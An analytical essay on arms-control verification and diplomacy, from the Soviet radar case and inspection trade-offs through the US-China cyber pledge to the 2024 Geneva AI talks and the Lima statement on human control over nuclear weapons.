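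In 1987 the Soviet government let members of the US Congress visit the unfinished radar site. Two years later its foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, admitted that the radar broke the treaty, and the Soviet Union agreed to dismantle it. Detection was quick, but it took six years and a different Soviet leadership to get an admission. The delay did the United States little harm, because a single radar couldn't protect the Soviet Union without many more interceptors, and there was time to respond if the Soviet Union began to build them.

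In this case Washington loudly called out a violation while staying in the treaty, although the National Institute for Public Policy also complains that it is generally reluctant to do so because it wants to protect the process. President George W. Bush gave six months' notice of withdrawal in December 2001 because he wanted defences against smaller states such as North Korea. Russia lost a limit on American defences that it had valued since 1972, and responded by abandoning START II, a treaty that would have banned land-based missiles with several warheads.

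### Why inspection can prevent a treaty

Satellites could watch missile silos and large radars, but most military activity is easier to hide. If inspectors could monitor it thoroughly enough, neither side would have to trust the other, and both would save the cost of an arms race. Coe and Vaynman argue that states still don't let inspectors in because an inspection that proves a base has no forbidden weapons may also show how to attack it.

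In the model, one state could secretly arm and another wants to stop it. A deal must give the monitoring state enough access that the chance of detection deters a secret programme, but not so much that it would do better to exploit what it has learned. If the access needed for deterrence reveals too much, no deal is possible.

A worked example with invented numbers shows where the first condition comes from. Suppose a state is 10 points better off if the deal lasts than if it collapses. A secret programme would use up 1 point and have a one-in-five chance of succeeding in a year. Success would leave the state 30 points better off than a collapse. The expected gain from cheating is then 0.2 × 30 − 1, or 5 points. But the state loses the deal's 10 points if the programme succeeds or the other side detects it first. If d is the chance of detecting an unfinished programme, the expected loss is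 10 × (0.2 + 0.8d). This matches or exceeds the gain only if d is at least 0.375.

If satellites and spies can already detect 40 per cent of such programmes, the two states can make a deal without inspectors, as the naval powers did. If they detect only 20 per cent, the state will have to open some of its facilities. But if any access that raises detection above 30 per cent would also expose its weaknesses to attack, it will refuse, and both states will go on arming. The simple threshold dL used earlier assumed a fixed chance of detection, but here a state can raise that chance, though it may be afraid to.

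A faster programme makes the problem worse. If its chance of succeeding in a year is 30% instead of 20%, the expected gain from cheating rises to 8, and d must be at least 0.71.

Coe and Vaynman found this trade-off in several negotiations. Between the world wars, France would not limit armies or air forces without inspections, because civilian aircraft factories could quickly switch to making bombers. Britain refused inspections. The Admiralty admitted privately that some of its stocks had fallen dangerously low, which was acceptable only as long as other countries didn't know.

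Iraq was a more serious case. It had ended its illegal weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors at Saddam Hussein's palaces and at the office responsible for his personal security, which had also been in charge of hiding the weapons. The United States was trying to overthrow Saddam, and the CIA reportedly used inspection visits to contact plotters. American officials mostly took the obstruction as proof that Iraq still had something to hide. Iraq's attempt to protect secrets about Saddam's security had led them to a false belief about its weapons, which contributed to the 2003 war.

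The trade-off can change, though. In the early 1980s the United States proposed letting inspectors go anywhere at any time to enforce a ban on medium-range nuclear missiles. The Soviet Union refused, and American officials later realised they couldn't accept such visits themselves. For the 1987 treaty, they designed a sensor for the exit of a missile factory that would detect a banned missile without revealing the design of permitted ones. Gorbachev's government had also decided that its generals resisted inspection more to hide waste and incompetence than to protect real secrets. According to New Books Network's *Enemies in Agreement*, a summary of Vaynman's 2026 book, she has since argued more generally that uncertainty caused by political change at home, such as a new leader, can make arms control possible.

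Governments signed the Biological Weapons Convention without any way to detect cheating. This doesn't contradict Coe and Vaynman's theory, because they count something as a deal only if it actually prevents arming, and the convention didn't stop the Soviet Union from arming. Their theory is better at predicting which treaties will restrain states than which ones states will sign.

### What inspectors could check in AI

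R Street thinks AI is a poor candidate for any limits because there is "no equivalent of naval tonnage". Nobody can reliably judge a model's ability from its number of parameters, the adjustable values it learns in training. R Street adds that a research programme that keeps to a treaty would look the same as one that breaks it. This is a strong objection to a treaty that limits what AI can do, but a weaker one to a treaty that limits the equipment needed to build it.

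Big data centres, like battleships, are hard to hide. The largest use as much electricity as a city, and satellites can photograph their buildings, cooling equipment and power lines. Training a frontier model takes many thousands of specialised chips, which only a few companies can make, so governments could also compare sales records with the number of chips a country declares. A treaty that only required each side to declare its largest sites might need no inspectors.

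What happens inside a data centre is much harder to see. The same chips can answer customers' questions, train a new model or help plan air strikes, so a data centre also resembles the aircraft factories that negotiators failed to limit in the 1920s. Vaynman and Volpe (2023) argue in *Dual Use Deception* that technologies with both civilian and military uses are hardest to control when outsiders can't tell those uses apart and when the technologies are spread throughout the economy and the armed forces. AI meets both conditions. Satellite images might reveal a new data centre without showing how capable its models are, just as spies knew about Japan's battleships but underestimated them.

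Algorithms and model weights are even harder to observe. A better training method lets a developer get more from the same chips, and a few researchers can memorize it. Weights, the numbers that make up most of a trained model, can be copied onto a handful of disks, so an inspector could confirm that a company had deleted one copy but not that no others existed. A promise never to possess a certain kind of model would therefore be about as hard to check as the ban on germ weapons. A limit on chips would also weaken as training methods improved, and it would give companies more reason to improve them, much as navies turned to cruisers when they could no longer build battleships.

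Rules on how developers use their chips fall between these cases. Suppose the United States and China agreed to give notice before any training run above a certain size. To check this from inside a data centre, inspectors might need to know which chips were working together and for how long. The same building would also hold the company's model weights, training methods, customer data and perhaps military work. Companies in each country would fear that the other country's inspectors would steal their models.

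A device like the sensor at the missile factory might reduce the risk. It could measure the traffic between groups of chips and report only whether it had passed an agreed level, which would suggest a large training run. Each side would have to be sure that the other hadn't tampered with the device or used it to send out secrets, and would also have to find any data centre the other hadn't declared. A neutral inspectorate could do some of this work, but Coe and Vaynman warn that states may doubt its impartiality or suspect that a rival's spies have joined it, as happened in Iraq.

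The two countries wouldn't face equal risks. American companies announce many of their data centres, and journalists investigate others, so China can already learn a good deal. Chinese facilities are probably harder to study from outside. Because American export controls limit China's access to the best chips, Beijing may also want to conceal how many it has, especially if buyers got some illegally. Japan gave a similar reason for hiding its battleship plans in 1938. Washington might take China's refusal to share the number as evidence of a secret project when China was really hiding a shortage.

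## Cyber talks and the 2015 US-China pledge

Governments have also held talks about hacking, which resembles AI more closely than battleships or missile silos do. Hacking tools are software, so satellites can't count them. States keep their hacking units secret, private companies own most of the networks that hackers break into, and investigators often can't be sure who was behind an attack. In 2013 the United States and Russia set up channels to ask each other about cyber incidents. In 2015 the United States and China promised not to steal trade secrets for commercial gain.

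### The US-Russian cyber channel

Presidents Barack Obama and Vladimir Putin announced the channels in June 2013. According to the White House's *Fact Sheet*, the aim was to reduce the risk that "a misunderstood cyber incident could create instability or a crisis".

The two countries' computer emergency response teams, which help defend important networks, would exchange technical data about malware that seemed to come from the other's territory. Either government could also send a formal inquiry about a serious incident through the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, which already handled missile notices. A secure telephone line would connect the White House cybersecurity coordinator and a deputy secretary of Russia's Security Council in a crisis. A working group on cyber threats first met that November in Washington, according to the White House's *Joint Statement on the Inaugural Meeting of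 the U.S.-Russia Bilateral Presidential Commission*.

These measures made a warning more likely to reach the right people, though they didn't restrict what either country's hackers could do. Norway's notice of its 1995 rocket launch never reached the Russian radar crews, but a message between emergency response teams would go straight to engineers who could study the attack.

### The warning of October 2016

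In the summer of 2016, American officials concluded that Russia was interfering in the US presidential election, partly by releasing emails stolen from the Democratic Party. The administration gave Moscow at least five warnings before the vote, according to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Russian Active Measures Campaigns and Interference in the 2016 U.S. Election*. CIA director John Brennan warned the head of Russia's security service in August, and Obama warned Putin in person in September. Both Russians denied any interference. On 7 October the US government publicly blamed Russia for the email thefts. It also disclosed that someone had been probing state election systems, mostly from servers run by a Russian company, but wasn't ready to blame the Russian government for that.

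On 31 October, eight days before the election, Washington used the cyber channel for the first time. It sent the message over the risk reduction centres' link, which carries emails and attachments. NBC News obtained part of the text: "International law, including the law for armed conflict, applies to actions in cyberspace." The Senate committee knew of eight messages in the exchange, four from each side. Only three had any substance, and at least two of those were American. In its reply, Russia denied any connection with the activity and said it had also been a victim of some of it.

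It is hard to show that the exchange achieved anything. Susan Rice, Obama's national security adviser, told the committee that the administration considered its warning delivered when Obama spoke to Putin in September. She saw the channel as a way to answer Russia's frequent complaint that Washington didn't use standard official channels. Nikolai Murashov, a Russian cybersecurity official, later said the first official American request about the hacking of the Democratic National Committee had arrived only on 31 October. He said his agency had given specific answers, and he offered to publish the correspondence if Washington agreed, according to Fox Business' *Russian official offers to unveil correspondence with US*.

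Rice and other officials believed that the warnings as a whole had deterred Russia from doing something worse. The committee was less sure, and found that Russian military intelligence sent more than 100 emails carrying malware to election officials and organisations in Florida days before the vote, which was probably after the first message on the cyber channel.

The channel was for preventing misunderstandings, but there was little misunderstanding about the stolen emails, because American officials knew who had taken them. The probing of election systems was a better subject for an inquiry because Washington was unsure who was behind it, though a bare denial from Russia couldn't settle the matter.

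Russia continued to support the channel, at least in public. In *Statement by H.E. Mr. Vladimir Putin, President of the Russian Federation*, Putin (2020) proposed restoring a regular high-level dialogue and keeping communications open through the risk reduction centres and emergency response teams. This is weak evidence that Russia found the channel useful, because a government accused of hacking gives up almost nothing by making such a proposal.

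### The working group that China suspended

The United States complained mainly about Chinese theft from companies. Early in 2013, a widely publicised report known as APT1 traced years of such theft to a unit of the Chinese army. In April, Secretary of State John Kerry announced a US-China working group on cybersecurity, which first met in July, according to the Arms Control Association (2013). Robert Hormats, a senior State Department official, wanted the dialogue to be "a means to an end, and the end is really ending these practices" (Reuters' *US, China agree to work together on cyber security*, 2013). Meanwhile, Beijing could easily answer American complaints by pointing to Edward Snowden's leaks about American surveillance.

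The working group lasted about a year. On 19 May 2014 the US Justice Department charged five Chinese army officers with hacking American companies, the first time it had charged foreign officials with commercial cyber espionage. China immediately suspended the group. In *China Reacts Strongly to US Announcement of Indictment Against Chinese Personnel* (2014), the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs denied that the government or the military had ever stolen trade secrets and accused Washington of a "lack of sincerity". Kerry tried to revive the group in Beijing that July but failed, according to FCW's *No thawing of cyber tensions on Kerry's Beijing trip* (2014).

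The two governments understood each other's positions quite well. American officials accepted that all countries spy for political and military purposes but objected to stealing from one company to help another. In June 2014 China's vice foreign minister, Li Baodong, rejected this distinction as a double standard, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. A year later, Adam Segal, who directs the council's cyber programme, noted that none of the 127 outcomes listed for the two countries' main economic and strategic dialogue was a cyber agreement.

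### A threat before a state visit

In April 2015 Obama signed an order that allowed the United States to freeze the property of people involved in serious hacking. At the end of August, a few weeks before Xi Jinping's first state visit to the United States, the Washington Post reported that the administration was preparing "unprecedented" sanctions on Chinese companies and individuals who had gained from stolen secrets (Beattie 2015, *US Preparing Sanctions Over Alleged Chinese Cybertheft*).

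Some American officials wanted to impose the sanctions before Xi arrived, while others wanted to use the threat of them to win concessions from China, according to GigaLaw's *Obama Administration Debates Cyberwarfare Sanctions Against China* (2015). Xi sent Meng Jianzhu, a senior security official, to Washington for four days of talks. These included what DW's *US, China conclude cybersecurity talks* (2015) described as a "frank and open exchange" with Rice, and ended with an all-night meeting. Washington then put the sanctions on hold but kept them available, Fortune (2015) reported.

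China had long known what Washington wanted, so lack of information doesn't explain why it hadn't agreed earlier. Brookings' *Will the United States impose cyber sanctions on China?* reports that the president, several cabinet secretaries and the heads of American intelligence agencies had raised the thefts with their Chinese counterparts at every opportunity for years. By September 2015, Beijing also had reason to expect a penalty for refusing.

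### What the two presidents promised

On 25 September 2015 Obama announced a "common understanding" with Xi. Its main promise, as worded in the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2015), was that "neither country's government will conduct or knowingly support cyber-enabled theft of intellectual property". Intellectual property included trade secrets and other confidential business information, but the promise covered only theft "with the intent of providing competitive advantages to companies or commercial sectors".

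Xi had therefore accepted a version of the distinction Li had rejected the year before. China made similar commitments to Britain in 2015 and as a member of the G20, according to The Jakarta Post's *US indicts Chinese govt hackers over attacks in 12 countries* (2018).

Both governments also agreed to answer each other's requests for help with malicious cyber activity and to cooperate in investigations as far as their laws allowed. Ministers would meet twice a year to review how quickly and how well each side had responded, and the two sides would set up a hotline for disputes about requests. The text contained no penalty, but Obama threatened sanctions if the hacking continued (Spetalnick and Martina 2015, *Obama announces 'understanding' with China's Xi on cyber theft but remains wary*).

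### The difficulty of proving intent

The pledge did not ban theft of military secrets, even from a private company. It also allowed a government to deny responsibility for hackers it hadn't "knowingly" supported. To prove a violation, investigators would have to trace an intrusion to the Chinese state and then show that the state meant to help a business.

The second step is often harder. *Redline Drawn* (2016), a report by the American security company FireEye, describes hackers who collected data on navigation software at an American technology firm from August 2015 to March 2016. Such data might help a missile designer, a commercial manufacturer or both. FireEye said it couldn't reliably classify such thefts without seeing who used the data afterwards. An intelligence agency might know, but publishing its evidence could expose a source. Kimmel, the former diplomat, adds that neither government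 trusts the other to judge intent.

In the earlier model of a pledge, cheating was worth 5, restraint was worth 4 and getting caught reduced the value of cheating by L. With L at 4, the chance of detection had to be above 25 per cent to deter cheating. If American investigators discover 60 per cent of Chinese commercial thefts but can show a commercial purpose in only 30 per cent of those, the chance of punishment is 18 per cent, which is too low.

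Washington could instead punish every theft that looks commercial, without waiting for proof. But some of these thefts would be military spying, which the pledge allows. If d is the chance that Washington punishes China when it cheats and q is the chance that it does so when China has kept the pledge, cheating is worth 5 − dL and keeping the pledge is worth 4 − qL. Restraint can then hold only if (d − q)L exceeds 1. With d at 60 per cent, q at 40 per cent and L still at 4, cheating is worth 2.6 and keeping the pledge 2.4. China would be better off cheating, because keeping the pledge would lower its chance of being punished by only 20 percentage points.

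### FireEye's count of intrusions

The best public evidence on compliance in the first months comes from FireEye's report, published in June 2016. Its analysts reviewed activity since early 2013 by 72 groups they suspected of working from China or supporting Chinese state interests. They identified 262 compromises, defined as successful remote entries into a victim's network. Of these, 182 affected American organisations and 80 affected organisations in 25 other countries.

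FireEye linked intrusions to China from the hackers' tools, targets and resources, and from mistakes such as language settings left in malware. The number of active compromises fell from more than 70 in April 2014 to fewer than five in May 2016, according to FCW's *Chinese cyber espionage drops steadily, report says* (2016). Reuters' *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S* (2016) reported that security executives and government advisers thought China appeared to be keeping its promise.

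FireEye's count mostly covered its customers' networks, and the figures for the last few months were probably too low, because victims may not discover an intruder for a long time. But neither problem easily explains a fall of about 90 per cent over two years.

The fall in activity began in mid-2014, more than a year before Obama and Xi made the pledge, which is the bigger reason to doubt that the pledge caused it. Activity dropped again shortly before Xi's visit, and FireEye suggested that Beijing may have wanted to avoid bad publicity.

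The intrusions also continued. Between September 2015 and June 2016, 13 groups broke into corporate networks in the United States, Europe and Japan, including those of semiconductor, aerospace and healthcare companies. FireEye reported no confirmed theft of trade secrets from these networks after the pledge, though some intruders had packaged files and seemed about to send them out. The evidence shows that Chinese groups kept the access they would have needed to break the pledge, but it doesn't prove that China broke it in those months.

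### Why the intrusions fell

The timing of the decline fits the American indictments best, since the Justice Department charged the five officers just before it began. Those charges followed more than a year of public reports about Chinese hacking. The threat of sanctions came too late to have started the decline, but it may have contributed to the further decline before Xi's visit.

Xi was also reorganising the Chinese military. In February 2014 he took charge of a new group on internet security, and at the end of 2015 he moved cyber operations into a new branch, the Strategic Support Force. He was cracking down on officials who used state resources for their own purposes, too. Some of the earlier hacking may have been unauthorised work of this kind, in which case it could have declined without American pressure. FireEye's monthly chart combined all the countries, so it can't show whether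 hacking fell only in the United States, which would point to American pressure, or equally everywhere, which would fit the reorganisation better.

Some hackers also became harder to detect. One group developed new tools, some designed to avoid detection, after a report exposed its old ones in late 2014. But another group used the same tools from mid-2014 to June 2016, and FireEye saw no coordinated change in how the groups worked. A third group apparently stopped breaking into American organisations but continued in Taiwan, India and Japan. Better concealment may therefore explain part of the fall, but probably not most of it, unless many groups improved at about the same time without FireEye noticing.

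FireEye concluded that the pledge was "one point amongst dramatic changes" already under way and credited Xi's reforms, public exposure and American pressure. That is the most reasonable reading of its data. The pledge may still have kept intrusions low after September 2015, but nobody knows what would have happened without it.

### The thefts Washington reported in 2018

By 2018 the US government was openly accusing China of breaking the pledge. In March the US Trade Representative found that China was still using cyber intrusions to get American companies' commercial secrets, Asia Times reported. President Trump cited cyber theft as his fourth finding against China in the memorandum that led to new tariffs (Federal Register 2018). In November the Trade Representative said the thefts had become more frequent and sophisticated since March, according to FreightWaves' *USTR*.

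In December the US Department of Justice charged two Chinese men, Zhu and Zhang, as members of a hacking group called APT10. They had allegedly worked with China's main civilian intelligence agency, the Ministry of State Security. Prosecutors accused them of breaking into companies that manage other businesses' computer systems and using that access to reach clients in at least a dozen countries. The group's targets included pharmaceutical manufacturers, mining companies and makers of computer processors. In *Deputy Attorney General Rod J. Rosenstein Announces Charges Against Chinese Hackers*, Rosenstein called the hacking a violation of the 2015 commitment and noted that the department had recently announced three cases linked to a branch of the same ministry. Britain also accused China of breaking its promises.

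The trade findings are weaker evidence than the charges. The Trade Representative was building a case for tariffs and described a practice "spanning more than a decade", without distinguishing the quieter period after 2014. The prosecutors accused named people of specific acts, although these were still allegations. Rosenstein said the hackers gave business information to Chinese intelligence, which doesn't prove that Chinese companies received it. But the choice of targets makes it likely that the purpose was at least partly commercial.

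The men charged in 2014 were army officers, while the 2018 cases involved the Ministry of State Security. Xi's reforms may have ended the army's role in commercial hacking, and the ministry may later have taken it over. If so, some of the drop in hacking that FireEye measured was a pause while one agency replaced another.

### Failure or brief success

Kimmel calls the 2015 agreement "short-lived and unenforceable". In 2026 the Los Angeles Times reported that officials in Washington had come to believe Obama's cyber agreement put American companies at a disadvantage. The timing supports these critics, since intrusions began to fall before the pledge and American officials were reporting violations less than three years after it.

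The case for a brief success depends on the threat of sanctions. Years of complaints and a working group had produced no promise, but less than four weeks after reports of planned sanctions, Xi accepted a rule that his government had previously rejected. This is good evidence that the threat helped to produce the pledge, but weaker evidence that it produced compliance, because the indictments and Xi's reforms could also explain the fall in hacking.

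A weaker incentive to comply could also explain part of the later theft. The 2018 tariffs punished several Chinese practices together, so Beijing couldn't have avoided them just by ending commercial hacking. It then had less to lose by continuing, which would fit the reported increase after March. But the Trade Representative had found thefts before the tariffs, so the tariffs can't be the whole explanation.

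Calling the pledge "short-lived" therefore seems fair, but "unenforceable" is only partly right. The United States could penalize China, but the two countries had no agreed way to establish whether China had broken the rule. The twice-yearly meetings were for reviewing how well each side answered requests for help, not for ruling on thefts. By contrast, when Soviet and American naval officers discussed their encounters, they could ask whether a ship had come too close or a crew had aimed its guns without first agreeing on why it had done so.

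The White House has accused Chinese actors of copying American AI models. A pledge not to "knowingly support" such copying would raise the same problem of intent. It would be easier to judge whether a government had answered an inquiry about an AI agent on time or had made the agent's developer preserve its logs.

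## The 2024 Geneva talks and the Lima statement on nuclear weapons

The United States and China held their first official talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024 and reached no agreement. On 16 November, in Lima, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed on one sentence about human control of nuclear weapons. The same presidents were in office both times, which makes the two events easier to compare than treaties and hotlines from different decades. American and Chinese experts had been discussing military AI unofficially since 2019.

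### What the experts had already agreed

The Brookings Institution and Tsinghua's CISS ran one of the longest series of such talks, with money from the Berggruen Institute and the Minderoo Foundation. Their teams met in neutral countries and kept the discussions quiet, partly to help the two governments gain the confidence to deal with each other directly.

By spring 2024 they had reached several understandings, according to Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue*. They agreed that weapons that use AI should follow the laws of war and operate under appropriate human oversight or control, and that humans, not AI, must make the final decision to use nuclear weapons. These understandings didn't bind either government.

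The teams also found that they needed a glossary. At their ninth meeting, in Munich in February 2024, they discussed six terms, including "autonomous weapons systems". Each team explained how its own government's agencies defined each term. They compared these definitions but didn't try to write shared ones, and they published separate glossaries later that year. A year after the first glossary session, they proposed 20 more terms related to AI risk and each defined nine of them, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part I)* (2025).

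This method suits talks that aim to correct misperceptions, because a compromise definition might have hidden the differences. It is less useful for joint commitments, since two governments that promise not to build something must eventually agree on what it is.

### Two meanings of "autonomous weapon"

The American team used the Pentagon's definition. Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* (2024) defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". It still counts as autonomous if an operator is watching and can override it. The Pentagon doesn't ban such weapons, but it requires designs that let commanders and operators use "appropriate levels of human judgment".

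The Chinese team divided autonomous weapons into two classes, following a paper that China had submitted to a United Nations expert group in 2022. Tsinghua CISS's *Interim Findings on Artificial Intelligence Terms* (2024) lists five features that an "unacceptable" lethal autonomous weapon should have, at a minimum:

- It is lethal.
- It operates without human intervention or control for the whole mission.
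- Nobody can stop it after activation.
- It kills indiscriminately, whatever the conditions or targets.
- It learns from its surroundings and expands its abilities beyond what humans can predict.

China wants to prohibit these weapons and regulate "acceptable" ones, which may be highly autonomous but must stay under human control and let people intervene at any time.

Suppose a drone circles over a battlefield, recognises enemy radar vehicles and attacks them without human approval, but its operator can call it back. It is an autonomous weapon under the American definition, but not an unacceptable one under the Chinese definition, because someone can stop it and it doesn't attack indiscriminately. If China proposed a ban on unacceptable autonomous weapons, an American official who had only the Pentagon's definition in mind might think China was offering to give up drones like this one. When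 China later deployed some, the official would accuse it of cheating, although it had kept its promise.

Experts have run into similar confusion. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who was the first director of the Pentagon's Joint AI Center, joined a series of unofficial talks with China around 2020. He said the two sides looked at lethal autonomous weapons differently and "were talking past each other" until they wrote their ideas down, according to DefenseScoop's *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI* (2024). Even simple words caused trouble, because the Chinese might use a word that translates as "platform" where the Americans might say "system".

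Talking can easily clear up this kind of misperception, and neither side has to take the other's word, because both definitions come from published documents. A careful reader could have found the difference without a meeting, but people are unlikely to look up a word they think they already understand.

A clear definition may also reveal a conflict of interest. Few commanders would want a weapon they couldn't stop, so China would give up very little by agreeing to ban weapons with all five features. If Beijing chose its definition for that reason, explaining it would correct the American official's mistake but bring the two governments no closer to a ban.

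The talks Shanahan joined also included simulations. In one, a faulty algorithm causes one country's weapon to hit a plane and kill a pilot from the other country. A former senior US official told DefenseScoop that participants soon realised neither side would believe this explanation because relations were so tense. The official thought this had persuaded the Chinese experts that broad principles weren't enough. The group then began drafting standards for investigating such accidents, since neither country would let the other's government lead an inquiry into its military.

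### The agreement Washington wanted at Woodside

Biden and Xi authorised the Geneva talks at their November 2023 summit in Woodside, California. An American participant in the unofficial talks that Shanahan joined told DefenseScoop that AI probably wouldn't have been among the summit's results without such work. Participants tend to think their meetings matter, but officials do need someone to explain a new subject to them before they recommend it to a president.

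Before the summit, the *South China Morning Post* had reported that the two leaders would pledge to ban AI from autonomous weapons and from the control of nuclear warheads. Breaking Defense's *Biden launches AI risk and safety talks with China* (2023) reports that Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund, a Washington think tank, confirmed the White House's interest in limiting AI's use in nuclear control. Lawfare's *Too Much Too Soon* cites news reports indicating that Washington wanted such an agreement, or at least a formal dialogue on it. China wasn't ready to commit, so the presidents agreed only to hold talks.

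American officials had lowered their expectations by the following May. One said the two countries would exchange views on technical risks in Geneva, including how each defined "risk" and "safety", but would not issue a joint statement (Han (2024), in *Beijing, Washington to hold first high-level talks on ‘risks’*). Another ruled out technical collaboration and joint frontier research, and said American policies to protect technology were "not up for negotiation" (CNBC Africa's *US, China meet in Geneva to discuss AI risks*).

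According to China-US Focus' *China and the United States Begin Official AI Dialogue* (2024), the Chinese delegation wanted to reverse the tightening American limits on technology and proposed joint AI research projects. Washington had rejected both main requests before the meeting began.

### Who went to Geneva

Tarun Chhabra, the White House's senior director for technology and national security, and Seth Center, the State Department's acting envoy for critical and emerging technology, led the American delegation, which also included Commerce Department officials. China sent officials from its foreign ministry, its science and industry ministries, its main economic planning agency, its internet regulator and the Communist Party's foreign affairs office, according to the White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks on AI* (2024).

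Both governments described the discussion as constructive, but they reported different complaints. The American readout mentioned concerns about the misuse of AI, "including by the PRC", and left out export controls. The Chinese readout, in CGTN's *China, U.S. hold first meeting of inter-governmental dialogue on AI* (2024), stated China's "solemn position" on American restrictions but didn't mention misuse. China also wanted the United Nations to be the main channel for governing AI, while the American readout referred only to building "global consensus".

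Many Americans have since described the meeting as a mismatch. In *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, Singer (2026) writes that the United States brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while China brought foreign policy experts who wanted export controls lifted. In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) give a similar account. They add that the meeting focused on military uses of AI, but neither government's readout supports this.

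The contrast is partly right. The Chinese foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania led China's delegation, rather than officials who specialise in AI. But the delegation also included agencies that regulate AI in China, and the two Americans who led the US side attended as policy officials, whatever their technical knowledge. The delegations differed mainly in who led them and what those leaders' jobs were.

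### American and Chinese memories of the meeting

Two years later, four people who attended gave the Los Angeles Times the most detailed account of the discussion. A large American delegation arrived with high hopes. The Chinese officials dismissed its concerns about runaway AI as academic and quickly turned to export controls, which they saw as an attempt to hold China back. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said that the Chinese "naturally" saw any American proposal for limits as "a trap".

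Ryan Hass, a Brookings scholar who worked on China policy in the Obama administration, called the effort "shambolic" and "diplomatically unprepared" in Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026). He thought the two sides arrived with different expectations about the agenda and the results, and should have agreed on both in advance.

These accounts may reflect hindsight. The high hopes they describe don't fit well with May 2024, when officials said they expected no joint statement and played down the chance of results. The delegates may simply have hoped for a better conversation. The accounts also date from mid-2026, when Washington was considering new talks and former officials had reason to emphasise past mistakes.

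Chinese accounts are fewer and more favorable. Soon after the meeting, a Chinese analyst wrote in Geopolitechs that it had been a "dialogue for the sake of dialogue", but called it a success because the two countries had discussed AI calmly while relations were tense. *Talks open window for cooperation* (Xu and Yang, 2024), published in the state newspaper *China Daily*, presented the talks as a new platform for the two countries to learn from each other's experience of governance. The analyst's view is more useful because state media had an obvious reason to be positive, although nothing in the analyst's article suggests that its author attended the talks.

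The analyst, who had taken part in other discussions between experts from the two countries, described each side's doubts about the other. Americans wondered whether China took catastrophic risks seriously. Many Chinese experts thought their country was already ahead in regulation, since its companies had to watermark AI-generated content, use lawful training data and run safety evaluations. The United States relied mostly on voluntary promises from companies. A Chinese regulator could therefore have found it odd to hear from American officials that AI needed more safety.

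Chinese experts also thought export controls were already hurting their country's AI industry, while the dangers Americans described were distant. According to Project Syndicate's *Managing the Sino-American AI Race*, many considered the American approach disingenuous or an attempt to keep China in second place.

### Whether Geneva failed

The Geneva meeting produced no joint commitment, but the US government hadn't asked for one. It is fairer to judge the meeting by whether either government left with a more accurate understanding of the other.

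If the account of their disappointment is right, American officials had wanted to discuss the dangers of AI separately from the rest of the relationship, and they learned that China would not. They could have guessed this from years of Chinese complaints about export controls, but apparently some delegates had not. The Chinese side probably learned less, because the talks confirmed its existing belief that Washington wanted to talk about risk while keeping its restrictions.

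Hass is right that better preparation would have avoided surprises about the agenda, but the governments would still have disagreed because the United States had refused in advance to discuss what China wanted most. Even a well-prepared meeting might have produced only a clear statement of that disagreement, unless the governments had been willing to consider exchanging chips for safety commitments.

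The talks also did not settle whether the Chinese officials meant what they said about runaway AI. Sullivan thinks they did. On that view, China was more interested in using AI across its economy than in building systems as capable as people, so the American warnings seemed abstract. Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department and attended the Geneva talks, doubts China's claims that it is neither interested in such systems nor aware of their risks. He notes that some leaders of Chinese AI companies have said they may never catch up with their American competitors because they lack computing power.

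Two officials from the same administration thus drew opposite conclusions about Chinese beliefs. This is the information problem Fearon described. A government that is behind in a race may sincerely see no race, or it may deny racing in the hope of better terms. In one day of talks, it is much harder to learn what a government believes than what it asks for.

The Chinese analyst expected a second round, but none followed for more than two years. Sullivan blames the Trump administration, which showed little interest when he urged its incoming officials to continue the dialogue. That can't be the whole explanation, since Biden stayed in office for eight months after Geneva without holding another round.

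### One sentence at Lima

China was still resisting a nuclear pledge in September 2024, when about 60 countries at a summit in Seoul adopted a non-binding text on military AI. The text called for human control and involvement in "all actions" concerning the use of nuclear weapons. China attended but didn't sign, according to GZERO Media's *China's nuclear noncommitment*. The White House had already disclosed that Beijing refused to commit to keeping humans in control of such decisions.

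Two months later, while in Lima for a Pacific economic summit, Biden and Xi "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" (White House, *Readout of President Joe Biden’s Meeting with President Xi Jinping*, 2024). WUTC (2024), an American public radio station, reported that China had never said this before.

The Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson's account of the meeting, *An Overview of the Meeting Between Chinese and US Presidents in Lima* (2024), used the same words in English. Both governments also reported that the presidents had stressed the need to develop military AI prudently and responsibly. Such close agreement is unusual. The two governments' accounts of the Woodside summit differed over AI, as did their accounts of the 2026 Shenzhen summit. Officials had almost certainly negotiated the Lima wording beforehand.

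The Chinese and U.S. readouts didn't match exactly. China's main readout, reproduced in Pekingnology's *Chinese, U.S. readouts of Xi-Biden meeting in Lima*, includes the sentence on nuclear weapons but not the ones on AI risks or military AI. The nuclear sentence doesn't mention AI, so its meaning depends on the surrounding paragraph. Xinhua, China's official news agency, made the point explicit in *Xi, Biden affirm need to enhance international AI cooperation* (2024) by writing that humans should have control "instead of AI".

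### What the sentence leaves out

The Lima sentence applies only to the decision to use nuclear weapons. It rules out a system that launches them by itself, but either country may use AI in the rest of nuclear command and control. That includes the sensors that detect an attack, the networks that carry warnings and orders, and the tools that help officers plan a response. The Los Angeles Times described a much broader commitment than the two sides affirmed when it wrote in 2026 that they had agreed to keep AI "out of the command and control of nuclear weapons".

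Mennesson and Harjani (2025) describe several of these other uses in *AI, NC3 and the Future of Strategic Stability*, a paper on nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) from the Singapore research school RSIS. AI could combine data from many sensors, help with planning, or predict when equipment needs maintenance. The paper also notes that AI might make early warning faster and more accurate, and that states have long automated parts of their nuclear systems. A complete ban could therefore do some harm, and it would also be hard to negotiate.

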